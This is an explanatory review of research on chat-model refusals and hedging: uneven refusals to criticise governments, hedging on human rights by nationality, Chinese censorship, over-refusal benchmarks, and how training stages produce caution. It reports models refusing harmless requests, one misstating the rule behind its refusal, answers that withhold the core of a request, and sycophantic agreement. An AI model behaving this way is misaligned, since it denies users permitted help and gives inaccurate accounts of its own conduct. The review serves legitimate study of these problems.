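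## Do chat models avoid some topics systematically?

A chat model that won't take a side on the death penalty may be following a general rule about political questions. Such a rule at least treats everyone alike. It is more worrying if the model's willingness to answer depends on which country, leader or group the user mentions. Users rarely notice this, because each of them sees only one version of the answer. Researchers can detect it by changing that one element of a prompt and keeping the rest the same, as in this invented pair:

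- "Write a limerick making fun of the King of Norway."
- "Write a limerick making fun of the King of Jordan."

Suppose a model refuses the first prompt 2 times out of 50 and the second 20 times out of 50. That gap is too large to be chance, and a general rule against mocking monarchs would block both limericks, so something about the two kings or their countries affects the answer. One pair isn't enough to identify it, because Norway and Jordan differ in their laws, in their politics and in how much English text there is about them. Comparing several countries that share a feature with several that lack it narrows down the possibilities.

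The method detects only uneven avoidance. A model that refused every limerick about a king would pass.

### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) applies this method to ten models from six companies. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. One of the ten models is Meta's, but Meta had no role in the research.

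In March 2026, the Board sent the models seven kinds of request about ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place, the requests named four targets: a high office, a particular leader, a governing institution and the government as a whole. The Board wrote every prompt in English, sent it five times from an address in Australia, and collected 13,524 answers.

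Two of the requests asked for critical material. One mentioned a local protest and asked for a flyer criticising the target, and the other asked for a satirical limerick. Models refused these requests 34% of the time for the restrictive places and 14% of the time for the permissive ones. The table covers the eight models for which the Board's text gives both rates.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
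|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Five of these models show a large gap and three show almost none, so building a chat model doesn't inevitably produce the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest rate here but refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's own political test.

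The Board also estimates that, for a given model and target, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. Odds are the number of refusals divided by the number of other answers, so this figure isn't a ratio of refusal rates, which differ overall by a factor of 2.4. The estimate is imprecise because the sample has only ten places, and its confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27.

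When asked for five flyers against each of several leaders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the King of Thailand. It refused four of the five against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In one refusal it claimed to follow a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but the flyers against Trump and Charles show that it followed no such rule. A model's explanation of a refusal is therefore poor evidence of the cause, as the Board warns.

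Local law is an imperfect guide to which targets models avoid. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, although Turkey is in the restrictive group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places, although Taiwan has strong protections for free speech. Sensitivity about China's claim to the island is a more likely reason than Taiwanese law. (For some other models, the Board's figures on Taiwan contradict its text. They give Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25%, for example, when the text reports no refusals at all.)

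Three more requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion: whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. Models declined 41% of these requests for both groups of places. Here the choice of model mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most reluctant, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models almost never declined. Gemini 3 Flash would write a flyer against anyone but was reluctant to say what it thought of them, which suggests that it was avoiding personal opinions and not the subject. (The last two requests involved violence against the authorities, and models refused more than 90% of them for both groups.)

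When models did give an opinion, they were less likely to support the restrictive governments but more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against them. The models' reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers against protesting, compared with 12% for the permissive governments.

Concern for the user's safety could therefore explain part of the gap in refusals too. The Board objects that someone in Brisbane can legally make a flyer criticising the Saudi government. But the prompts mentioned a protest in the country concerned and didn't mention Australia, so it was reasonable to infer that the user was in that country and might face prison. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits a concern for protesters' safety. This concern doesn't fully excuse the refusals, since a model could write the flyer and add a warning about the law.

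### Hedging about human rights

A model can also treat groups differently without refusing to answer. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (*Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, 2026) looked for this in answers about rights that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants to everyone. They wrote 23 questions like "Should people from Cuba have the right to own property?" and asked seven models each one about just over 200 nationalities and stateless peoples, which gave 4,738 answers per model.

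They counted an answer as hedged if it raised an opposing view without strongly refuting it. Merely describing how well a country protects the right in practice did not count. In one example, a model said yes when asked whether a persecuted minority should have the right to return to its country. When asked the same about people from another country, it called the matter complex and listed arguments against the right, including national security.

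For four of the seven models, hedging depended on the group to a statistically significant degree. Javed and colleagues measure the strength of that dependence with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / n)

Here n is the number of answers, and χ² measures how far the hedged answers depart from an even spread across the groups. V is 0 if every group has the same rate of hedging, and 1 if the group completely determines whether the model hedges. With about 206 groups, V would be around 0.21 even if the hedged answers were spread at random, because some groups would get more than others by chance. The last column corrects for this by using √(V² − 0.21²). The number of hedged answers can be calculated from the published results for each group.

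| Model | Hedged answers, of 4,738 | Groups with at least one | V | V beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 90 | 28.6% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 25 | 10.7% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 9 | 3.9% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 2.4% | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The evidence for the effect is convincing in Gemini 2.5 Pro's case. The model hedged on six of the 23 questions about Cuba, six about Singapore, and five each about Palestine and the Sahrawis of Western Sahara, but on none of the questions about most groups.

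The evidence against the Claude models is much weaker. Sonnet 4's result depends on two of its six hedges, which both concerned Palestine. If six hedges fell at random, at least two would land on the same group about 7% of the time. For Opus 4.1, which hedged nine times, the figure is about 15%. Neither result meets the usual 5% threshold, and the chi-square test that Javed and colleagues used is unreliable when hedges are so rare. The evidence against GPT-4.1 is borderline.

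Javed and colleagues conclude that the group itself matters more than whether it is stateless or in conflict, because V is much smaller for those features. However, chance inflates V far more with 206 groups than with two or five categories, so the raw values aren't comparable. Hedging also depended on the right. No model hedged about slavery or torture, and the models hedged most about the right to take part in elections. For GPT-4.1, after the same correction for chance, the right mattered slightly more than the group (0.12 against 0.10).

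Adding "Given their history" to the questions made all seven models' hedging vary significantly by group. Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged at least once for 21.3% of groups, up from 2.9%. Some of this increase is understandable, since the new wording prompts the model to look for complications. But a right that belongs to everyone doesn't depend on a group's history, so it would have been better to reject the suggestion that it does.

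### Political censorship in Chinese models

In China, models avoid some topics to comply with written state rules. Regulations that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank.

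Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

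ChatGLM's refusals included the statement, in translation, that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". The model gave this statement, which resembles an ordinary disclaimer, instead of an answer.

The Chinese models also evaded questions without refusing to answer. One described internet censorship as managing the internet in accordance with the law and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another called Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6–10% for the American models. Some of these errors could come from a lack of knowledge rather than evasion.

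Pan and Xu tested two other explanations for the refusals. The first was Chinese-language training text, which should make the models refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models. The second was that Chinese developers built more cautious or less capable models, which should make the gap just as wide on less sensitive political questions. The gap was much narrower on 30 such questions, whose subjects users could look up on Baidu, China's censored search engine.

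ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the 2023 rules, refused least often. Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might also explain this, and that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models also date from 2023. But the rules demand this behaviour, and the regulator has publicly described making companies improve their blocking of politically sensitive content. Few other cases of avoidance have such a well-documented motive. (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, describe further blocks that five Chinese services impose outside the model.)

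The Oversight Board's results show a similar preference in newer DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 60 of the Board's opinion questions about China, and every answer favoured the authorities. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the authorities in 84% of its answers about China and 2% of its answers about Turkey. However, the DeepSeek models refused to write criticism of restrictive places about as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, so Chinese regulation can't be the main reason models refuse these requests.

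### Thin training data and strict graders

A model might hedge about a group because its training data contained little about that group. This could be true of Mistral 7B, the smallest model that Javed and colleagues tested. It most often failed to give a clear yes for the Marshall Islands (8 of 23 questions), followed by places such as the Comoros, Iceland and San Marino. These are small countries, and few people dispute their citizens' rights. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged most about Cuba, Singapore and Palestine, which feature in a great deal of political argument. A shortage of text is unlikely to explain that hedging, or refusals to criticise Xi Jinping.

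A model's training data may also contain a lot of text that leans one way. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* of how China's state media influences training data. The researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media 3% to almost 10% of the time. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also reports evidence of censorship bias in every model tested.

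ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that researchers in the *Nature* study asked ChatGPT in both English and Chinese whether China is a democracy. When asked in English, it answered that China is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. If the difference comes from the training text, a model can acquire a government's restrictions without any instruction from its developer, and before any rater has seen its answers.

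Grading rules can also make avoidance look more common than it is. The Oversight Board counted an answer as a refusal if it gave both sides roughly equal weight and reached no verdict. This is partly fair because the prompts required a yes or no, but it means the 41% refusal rate for opinions includes balanced answers that OpenAI and Anthropic would consider good. The rule is less likely to explain the gap in critical material, where most refusals were short and explicit. The Board's automated labels also matched human judgements in 97% of 390 test cases.

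To guard against this problem, Javed and colleagues excluded answers that only gave legal or practical context, and counted a hedge only if two AI graders agreed on it. The graders agreed on 96.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. If this is a simple percentage, they disagreed on about 150 answers and jointly identified only about 90 hedges. Requiring agreement reduces the risk of wrongly counting an answer as a hedge, but the true number of hedges could be considerably higher.

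### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and models sometimes refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" The measured rate of these mistaken refusals depends heavily on which harmless requests researchers choose.

Refusals seem uncommon in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. WildChat's compilers had removed toxic prompts, but some harmful ones may remain, so the rates for harmless requests are probably lower.

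Some tests use harmless prompts that are more likely to trigger a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran several of these tests on six models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models consistently refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older test, and between 15% and 45% on FalseReject, a newer test designed to be harder. Some of the refusals these tests record come from a separate filter, which accounted for about three quarters of Opus 5's total on another hard test.

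The rate can be far higher on a single subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the benign prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1% of all prompts, including the riskier ones. The benign set contains only 12 prompts, each asked five times, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between companies is too large to dismiss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an outside test in which Anthropic's later model Fable 5 also refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions.

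By contrast, Anthropic reports very low rates of needless refusal for Fable 5 on user wellbeing, political bias and other topics that its usage policy covers. Both findings can be true, because a model can have a low average refusal rate and still almost always avoid one subject.

Chat models probably refuse the more obviously harmless requests less often than they used to. The low scores on XSTest suggest this, although developers may have trained their models on well-known tests or similar prompts. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often. But its prompts test for harmful output, so the declines could include requests that the models should have refused.

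A model that refuses less can also respond worse to harmful requests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

A fall in refusals may also mean that models have started giving partial answers. For example, a model asked which household chemicals are dangerous to mix might explain why mixing cleaning products is risky but not name any combinations. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the grader. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs its human graders to count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. A grader that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss such an answer.

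Counting partial answers as well as refusals can reverse a trend. Suppose an old model refuses 10 of 100 harmless requests and fully answers the other 90, while a new model refuses 2, partly answers 12 and fully answers 86. Refusals have fallen by 80%, but the number of requests without a full answer has risen from 10 to 14.

There is little direct evidence of how far this shift has gone. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a potentially harmful request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. This suggests that the model discusses more before deciding, but doesn't show how often the user gets only part of an answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts "pivots" separately from refusals, and the label suggests answers that address something other than what the user asked for. Pivots made up 0.5–1.1% of answers to the WildChat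 prompts, so on everyday requests these three models still refused more often than they pivoted.

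## Do models show these patterns before preference training?

A finished chat model's refusals and neutral answers don't show which stage of training produced them, so the simplest check is to put the same questions to its base model. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues did this for political neutrality in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026). They collected posts on X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, then asked models to identify the position in a post and label their own view as support, oppose, neutral or not sure.

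All three chat models chose "neutral" much more often than their base versions did. The rate rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5 14B.

However, a model that picks a neutral label may not write a neutral reply. When Osman and colleagues had chat models write replies to the posts, few neutral positions stayed the same across formats. Base models also follow instructions poorly, so they may fail to use a label for reasons unrelated to politics. Llama's rate of exactly zero makes this plausible. Still, the format alone is unlikely to explain why the rate rose in models from three companies.

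Whether the chat models stayed neutral also depended on the wording of the question. Each post came with five versions, such as whether the model agreed with the position or whether it supported it. The consistency of Gemma's answers across the five versions fell from 60.8% in the base model to 49.5% in the chat model. Excluding "neutral" and "not sure" answers, it was about 68% for both. The chat model was therefore no more likely than the base model to switch sides, but it often took a side under one wording and stayed neutral under another.

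Osman and colleagues suggest that developers were trying to make their models more neutral. That may be right, but the comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of later stages. If Gemma already chose "neutral" 20% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, the example answers would account for nearly all of the rise, but if it did so only 4% of the time, the later stages would.

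### Which words change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests. At every point in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens mostly reflected style and caution. They included "However", "cannot", "sorry" and the start of "Remember", which typically introduced a closing reminder to the user. The two models differed most at the beginning of an answer and less as it went on.

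The small number of changed tokens understates the change in behaviour. Once an answer begins "I cannot", a base model will probably continue the refusal, so the method counts the rest of it as unchanged. Lin and colleagues saw the same effect with helpful answers, where a base model given the opening "Thank you for asking! The" could go on to answer the question fluently.

Lin and colleagues also examined Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, two chat models that had only supervised fine-tuning. Much the same words changed as in Llama 2's chat version, which also had preference training. A model can therefore acquire this cautious vocabulary without preference training of its own, or even without any fine-tuning. When they gave base models a system prompt and three sample answers that ended with safety-related disclaimers, the models' answers matched or beat those of some fully trained chat models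 in the researchers' evaluation.

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) repeated the comparison with larger Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models and with OLMo. It found that base models were uncertain about the next token at the points where chat models differed from them. On mathematics problems, when Llama 2's base version gave its most likely token less than a 10% chance, the chat version chose a different one over 90% of the time. Chat training seems mainly to change the output where the base model is uncertain. This fits the theory of preference training as reweighting, since a small change in probability can decide between several openings that are about equally likely, but it fits supervised fine-tuning equally well.

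One of their tests also produced unhelpfully noncommittal answers. The models had to say which way up a coin ends after several people each either flip it or leave it alone. The large Llama 2 and Gemma 2 chat models tended to answer that the chance was 50%. Llama 2's chat version got 38.3% of these questions right, compared with 47.7% for its base version. The chat models may have taken "flip" to mean "toss", in which case 50% is a sensible answer.

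Post-training doesn't make models more cautious in every respect, since Zhou and colleagues found that base models use more uncertain wording.

### Inaction and the word "no"

The preference for inaction in models' moral advice also seems to come from post-training. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the chat models GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans, then ran two further studies with about 480 people each.

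Some of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

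The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points when the question changed from doing something to not doing it. The models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A user could therefore get opposite advice by rewording the question.

To find the source of the two biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases strongly. The base version had neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always create the biases. The comparison is weaker evidence about what does create them, because Centaur learned to predict people's choices, and people don't share the bias towards "no".

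Maier told PsyPost that the cause was the effort to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. That description covers training on example answers as well as training on ratings, and the experiment didn't separate their effects. It also tested only one family of models.

A newer study casts doubt on whether the bias towards "no" is a form of caution. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same course of action, and measured the bias as

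b = P(endorses the action when "yes" endorses it) − P(endorses the action when "no" endorses it)

A consistent model scores 0. A model that always answers "no" never endorses the action under the first question and always endorses it under the second, so it scores 0 − 1 = −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, scored −0.91.

Huang swapped the order of the printed options to split that score into −0.70 from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. When the options were A and B instead of "yes" and "no", Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant tendency to reject the proposal. GPT-5.6 Luna's ordinary score was only −0.08, but the test with neutral labels showed a strong tendency to approve whatever the question proposed (+0.42).

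*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar in an older generation of models. Changing the English options from A and B to "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. The chat version of Llama 3.1 may therefore have learned to prefer the word "no" rather than to avoid approving of things. Huang didn't test base models, so that remains a guess. The bias towards inaction is separate, because it concerns which course the model recommends, not which word it uses.

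### Refusals from stage to stage

The separate training stages are easiest to see in refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning on the first token of example refusals, such as the start of "I'm sorry", helps explain the internal signal behind the chat model's refusals.

Supervised fine-tuning also determines how many harmless requests a model refuses, and the form of the example refusals matters a lot. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, with no preference training. In some versions, the refusals began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave reasons. Other versions moved the phrase, dropped it or dropped the reasons. The table shows how often two of the models answered harmless requests that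 look dangerous (from XSTest) and harmful ones (from the AdvBench test).

| Example refusals | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Mistral 7B, harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 39% | 49% | 2% | 1% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| Reasons, then stock phrase | 60% | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 2% | 4% |
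| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 83% | 4% | 6% |

After training on the stock phrase followed by reasons, Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it explained how and still warned against blowing up a house. The researchers argue that the stock phrase teaches a model to react to alarming words, while the reasons teach it to focus on what the user wants. A small drawback was that Mistral, when trained on the most specific reasons, answered 8% of a second set of harmful requests, up from zero.

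When a model refuses too much, developers might therefore find the cause in a few hundred example answers it was trained on, rather than in raters' preferences.

Experiments that apply different training methods to the same model support the same conclusion. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) used 900 questions about images that don't contain enough information to answer them, so declining is usually the right response. They trained versions of three chat models with supervised fine-tuning and with three preference methods: DPO, SimPO and ORPO. The table shows how often each version declined.

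| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

ORPO combines imitation of the preferred answer with a comparison between answers. The imitation probably explains why its results resemble those of supervised fine-tuning. DPO and SimPO only compare answers, and their effects were smaller and much less predictable. DPO raised the rate by less than five points in one model and by 54 points in another.

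Despite the high rates, up to 31% of the responses after supervised fine-tuning and up to 33% after ORPO were confused, containing both a refusal and an attempt to answer. No version refused a simple request to describe an image, so the training hadn't made the models refuse everything. All three were already chat models before this training, so the results show what each method can add to a trained model, but not where its original refusals came from.

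In some experiments, supervised fine-tuning makes a model refuse more harmless requests, and preference training then reverses the increase. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 carefully corrected examples raised its refusals of harmless requests from 9.6% to 40.5%. Preference training with DPO then lowered them to 11.0%. The model refused every harmful request throughout.

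Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning taught the model how to refuse and DPO taught it when to refuse. Their other results suggest that DPO may have mostly reversed the effects of supervised fine-tuning, including needless refusals. The original model wrote poor Hausa, supervised fine-tuning improved the quality of its refusals, and DPO undid almost all of that improvement. The model's helpfulness score also fell from 0.256 to 0.180 after supervised fine-tuning, then returned to 0.255 after DPO.

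### When the same preference training has different effects

A model's behaviour just before preference training doesn't fully predict what that training will do to it. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started from a partly trained OLMo 2 base model and made six copies. Each copy read a further 500 million tokens of one kind of text:

- general web pages
- web pages selected with a different filter
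- writing about values and how AI should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- mathematics
- synthetic educational material

All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included example refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs. After supervised fine-tuning, they were within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on general web pages, but by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. The other four copies had little or no consistent protection against this drop.

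A refusal rate can hide this kind of difference. If a model always gives its most probable answer, it will refuse whether the probability of refusal is 55% or 99%, but changing its answer takes far less training in the first case. Lu and colleagues didn't establish that this happened.

Preference training made both copies of the model refuse less, whereas the popular explanation predicts that they would refuse more. The preference pairs rewarded helpfulness and weren't designed to teach refusal. The drop isn't good evidence that raters disliked refusals, because refusals also fell when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy, although no rater took part and the reward depended only on the arithmetic. Further training of almost any kind may weaken a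 habit that it doesn't reinforce.

The protection that safety text provided nearly disappeared when the researchers trained the copies on that text before other material instead of last. It also shrank from about nine points to half a point when they started from a base model already trained on four trillion tokens, so a commercial model would need far more safety text to show the effect. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it kept a general tendency to refuse.

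### Chatbot text in the base model's training data

Base models train on web text, and since the release of ChatGPT some of that text has come from chatbots, so a base model could learn to disclaim or refuse before any post-training. In *MLLMEraser* (2025), the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B declines to write a misleading product review, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that found base models refusing some harmful instructions. By contrast, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that base models don't refuse by default, but already have the internal signal that chat models later use for refusing.

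A base model's refusal doesn't show where the model learned to refuse. It may have learned from chatbot transcripts, or from novels, emails and forum posts, in which people also turn down requests.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models pretrained on text with regular reflections on safety deliberately added. In one test, before any supervised fine-tuning, the share of attempts that drew out harmful text fell from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a second version. This is direct evidence that pretraining alone can make a model more cautious, although producing less harmful text isn't the same as refusing.

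*Safety Pretraining* (2025) comes closer to the chatbot explanation. It used generative models to turn harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and added these to the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* found that the resulting model, SafeLM, was prone to refusing harmless requests. It refused to describe a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that this was inappropriate, and to help with an advertisement for nappies because they are a children's product. These are two selected examples, and the invented conversations may not be the cause, because SafeLM's pretraining also included other safety material.

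Much less evidence supports the idea that models learn these habits from ordinary chatbot text picked up by accident. Šekrst found that "As an AI language model" was very rare in web text and that OLMo 2's base version seldom spoke of itself as an AI. The base models in the study of political posts came out in 2024 and 2025, well after ChatGPT's answers had begun to spread online, yet they chose "neutral" at most 5.1% of the time. The base version of Llama 3.1 also lacked the biases towards inaction and "no".

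Lu and colleagues also found that repeated exposure to the words of a refusal was not enough to reliably preserve refusals. Their text about values and AI behaviour contained more explicit refusals than their safety text did, but training on it did not consistently protect against the later loss of refusals.

Their experiment also shows how chatbot text could affect the final model without changing the base model's test results. The safety text had no visible effect after supervised fine-tuning and made a difference only at the next stage. Chatbot text might likewise make a habit easier to teach or harder to remove. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a base model, one on text with the chatbot answers filtered out, and giving both the same post-training.

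### Learning from another model's answers

Imitation of other models is easier to demonstrate, because developers do it deliberately, as they did with Tülu 3's example answers. In the experiment on the form of refusals, a large Llama chat model rewrote all 256 example refusals, and four smaller base models learned how to refuse by training on the rewrites. Vicuna, which shared its cautious vocabulary with Llama 2's chat version, learned from conversations people had with ChatGPT.

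Supervised fine-tuning gave Vicuna its habits, but the answers Vicuna was trained on came from ChatGPT, which had already been through preference training. A habit could therefore start with one company's raters and reach another company's model through example answers. Testing the second model before and after its own preference training would miss those raters' influence.

Imitation can also happen during preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* explains that in Olmo 3's rule-of-thumb pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote all the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. Nobody judged the individual answers, yet these pairs led to more sycophantic agreement than the GPT-judged pairs did.

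The same process could spread hedges or disclaimers, although the study measured only agreement. Suppose, for example, that the larger model hedges in 30% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, independently. Exactly one answer will contain a hedge in 38% of pairs, and the hedged answer will be the preferred one in 63% of those. DPO would treat this as a clear preference for hedging, even though no person or AI judge had expressed one.

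## Do human and AI raters reward hedging and avoidance?

The popular explanation holds only if raters tend to pick cautious answers over direct ones. Preference datasets record thousands of such choices, so researchers can check this. Human raters generally marked down hedges and refusals. The main exception was harmful requests, where Anthropic's raters preferred a refusal. AI raters are less consistent, and in one experiment a model trained on their ratings hedged more than twice as often.

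### Two explanations from 2022

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each blamed ratings for excessive caution in their own models.

Ouyang and colleagues illustrated InstructGPT's hedging with its reply to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin. GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed factors it depends on, including the distance between the cannonball and the pumpkin at impact, which is always zero. It named some likely outcomes only after that, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it.

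OpenAI told its raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that raters therefore gave high marks to answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference.

OpenAI's researchers didn't test this explanation or count how often InstructGPT hedged. They wrote the guidance that contractors used both to rank answers and to write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. If the call for humility applied to both tasks, InstructGPT could also have learned to hedge by imitating the example answers, before anyone ranked its own. Either way, the contractors were following OpenAI's instructions, so the pumpkin answer is poor evidence that people like hedging without being told to reward it.

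Anthropic was more definite. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote that the company's earlier assistant, the one that wouldn't choose between Democrats and Republicans, often refused to answer controversial questions. It could also get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. They attributed this ultimately to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

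The way Anthropic collected its ratings makes it plausible that raters rewarded hedging and avoidance. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. In the harmlessness task, they tried to get the model to say something harmful and then compared two of its answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues point out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. A vague answer is therefore hard to beat when raters judge only harmlessness, even if it would lose badly on helpfulness.

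Their paper doesn't report how often raters chose the evasive answer, and the explanation covers only harmful inputs. For it to account for refusals of merely controversial questions, the model must also have generalized its evasiveness to subjects that resembled the harmful ones.

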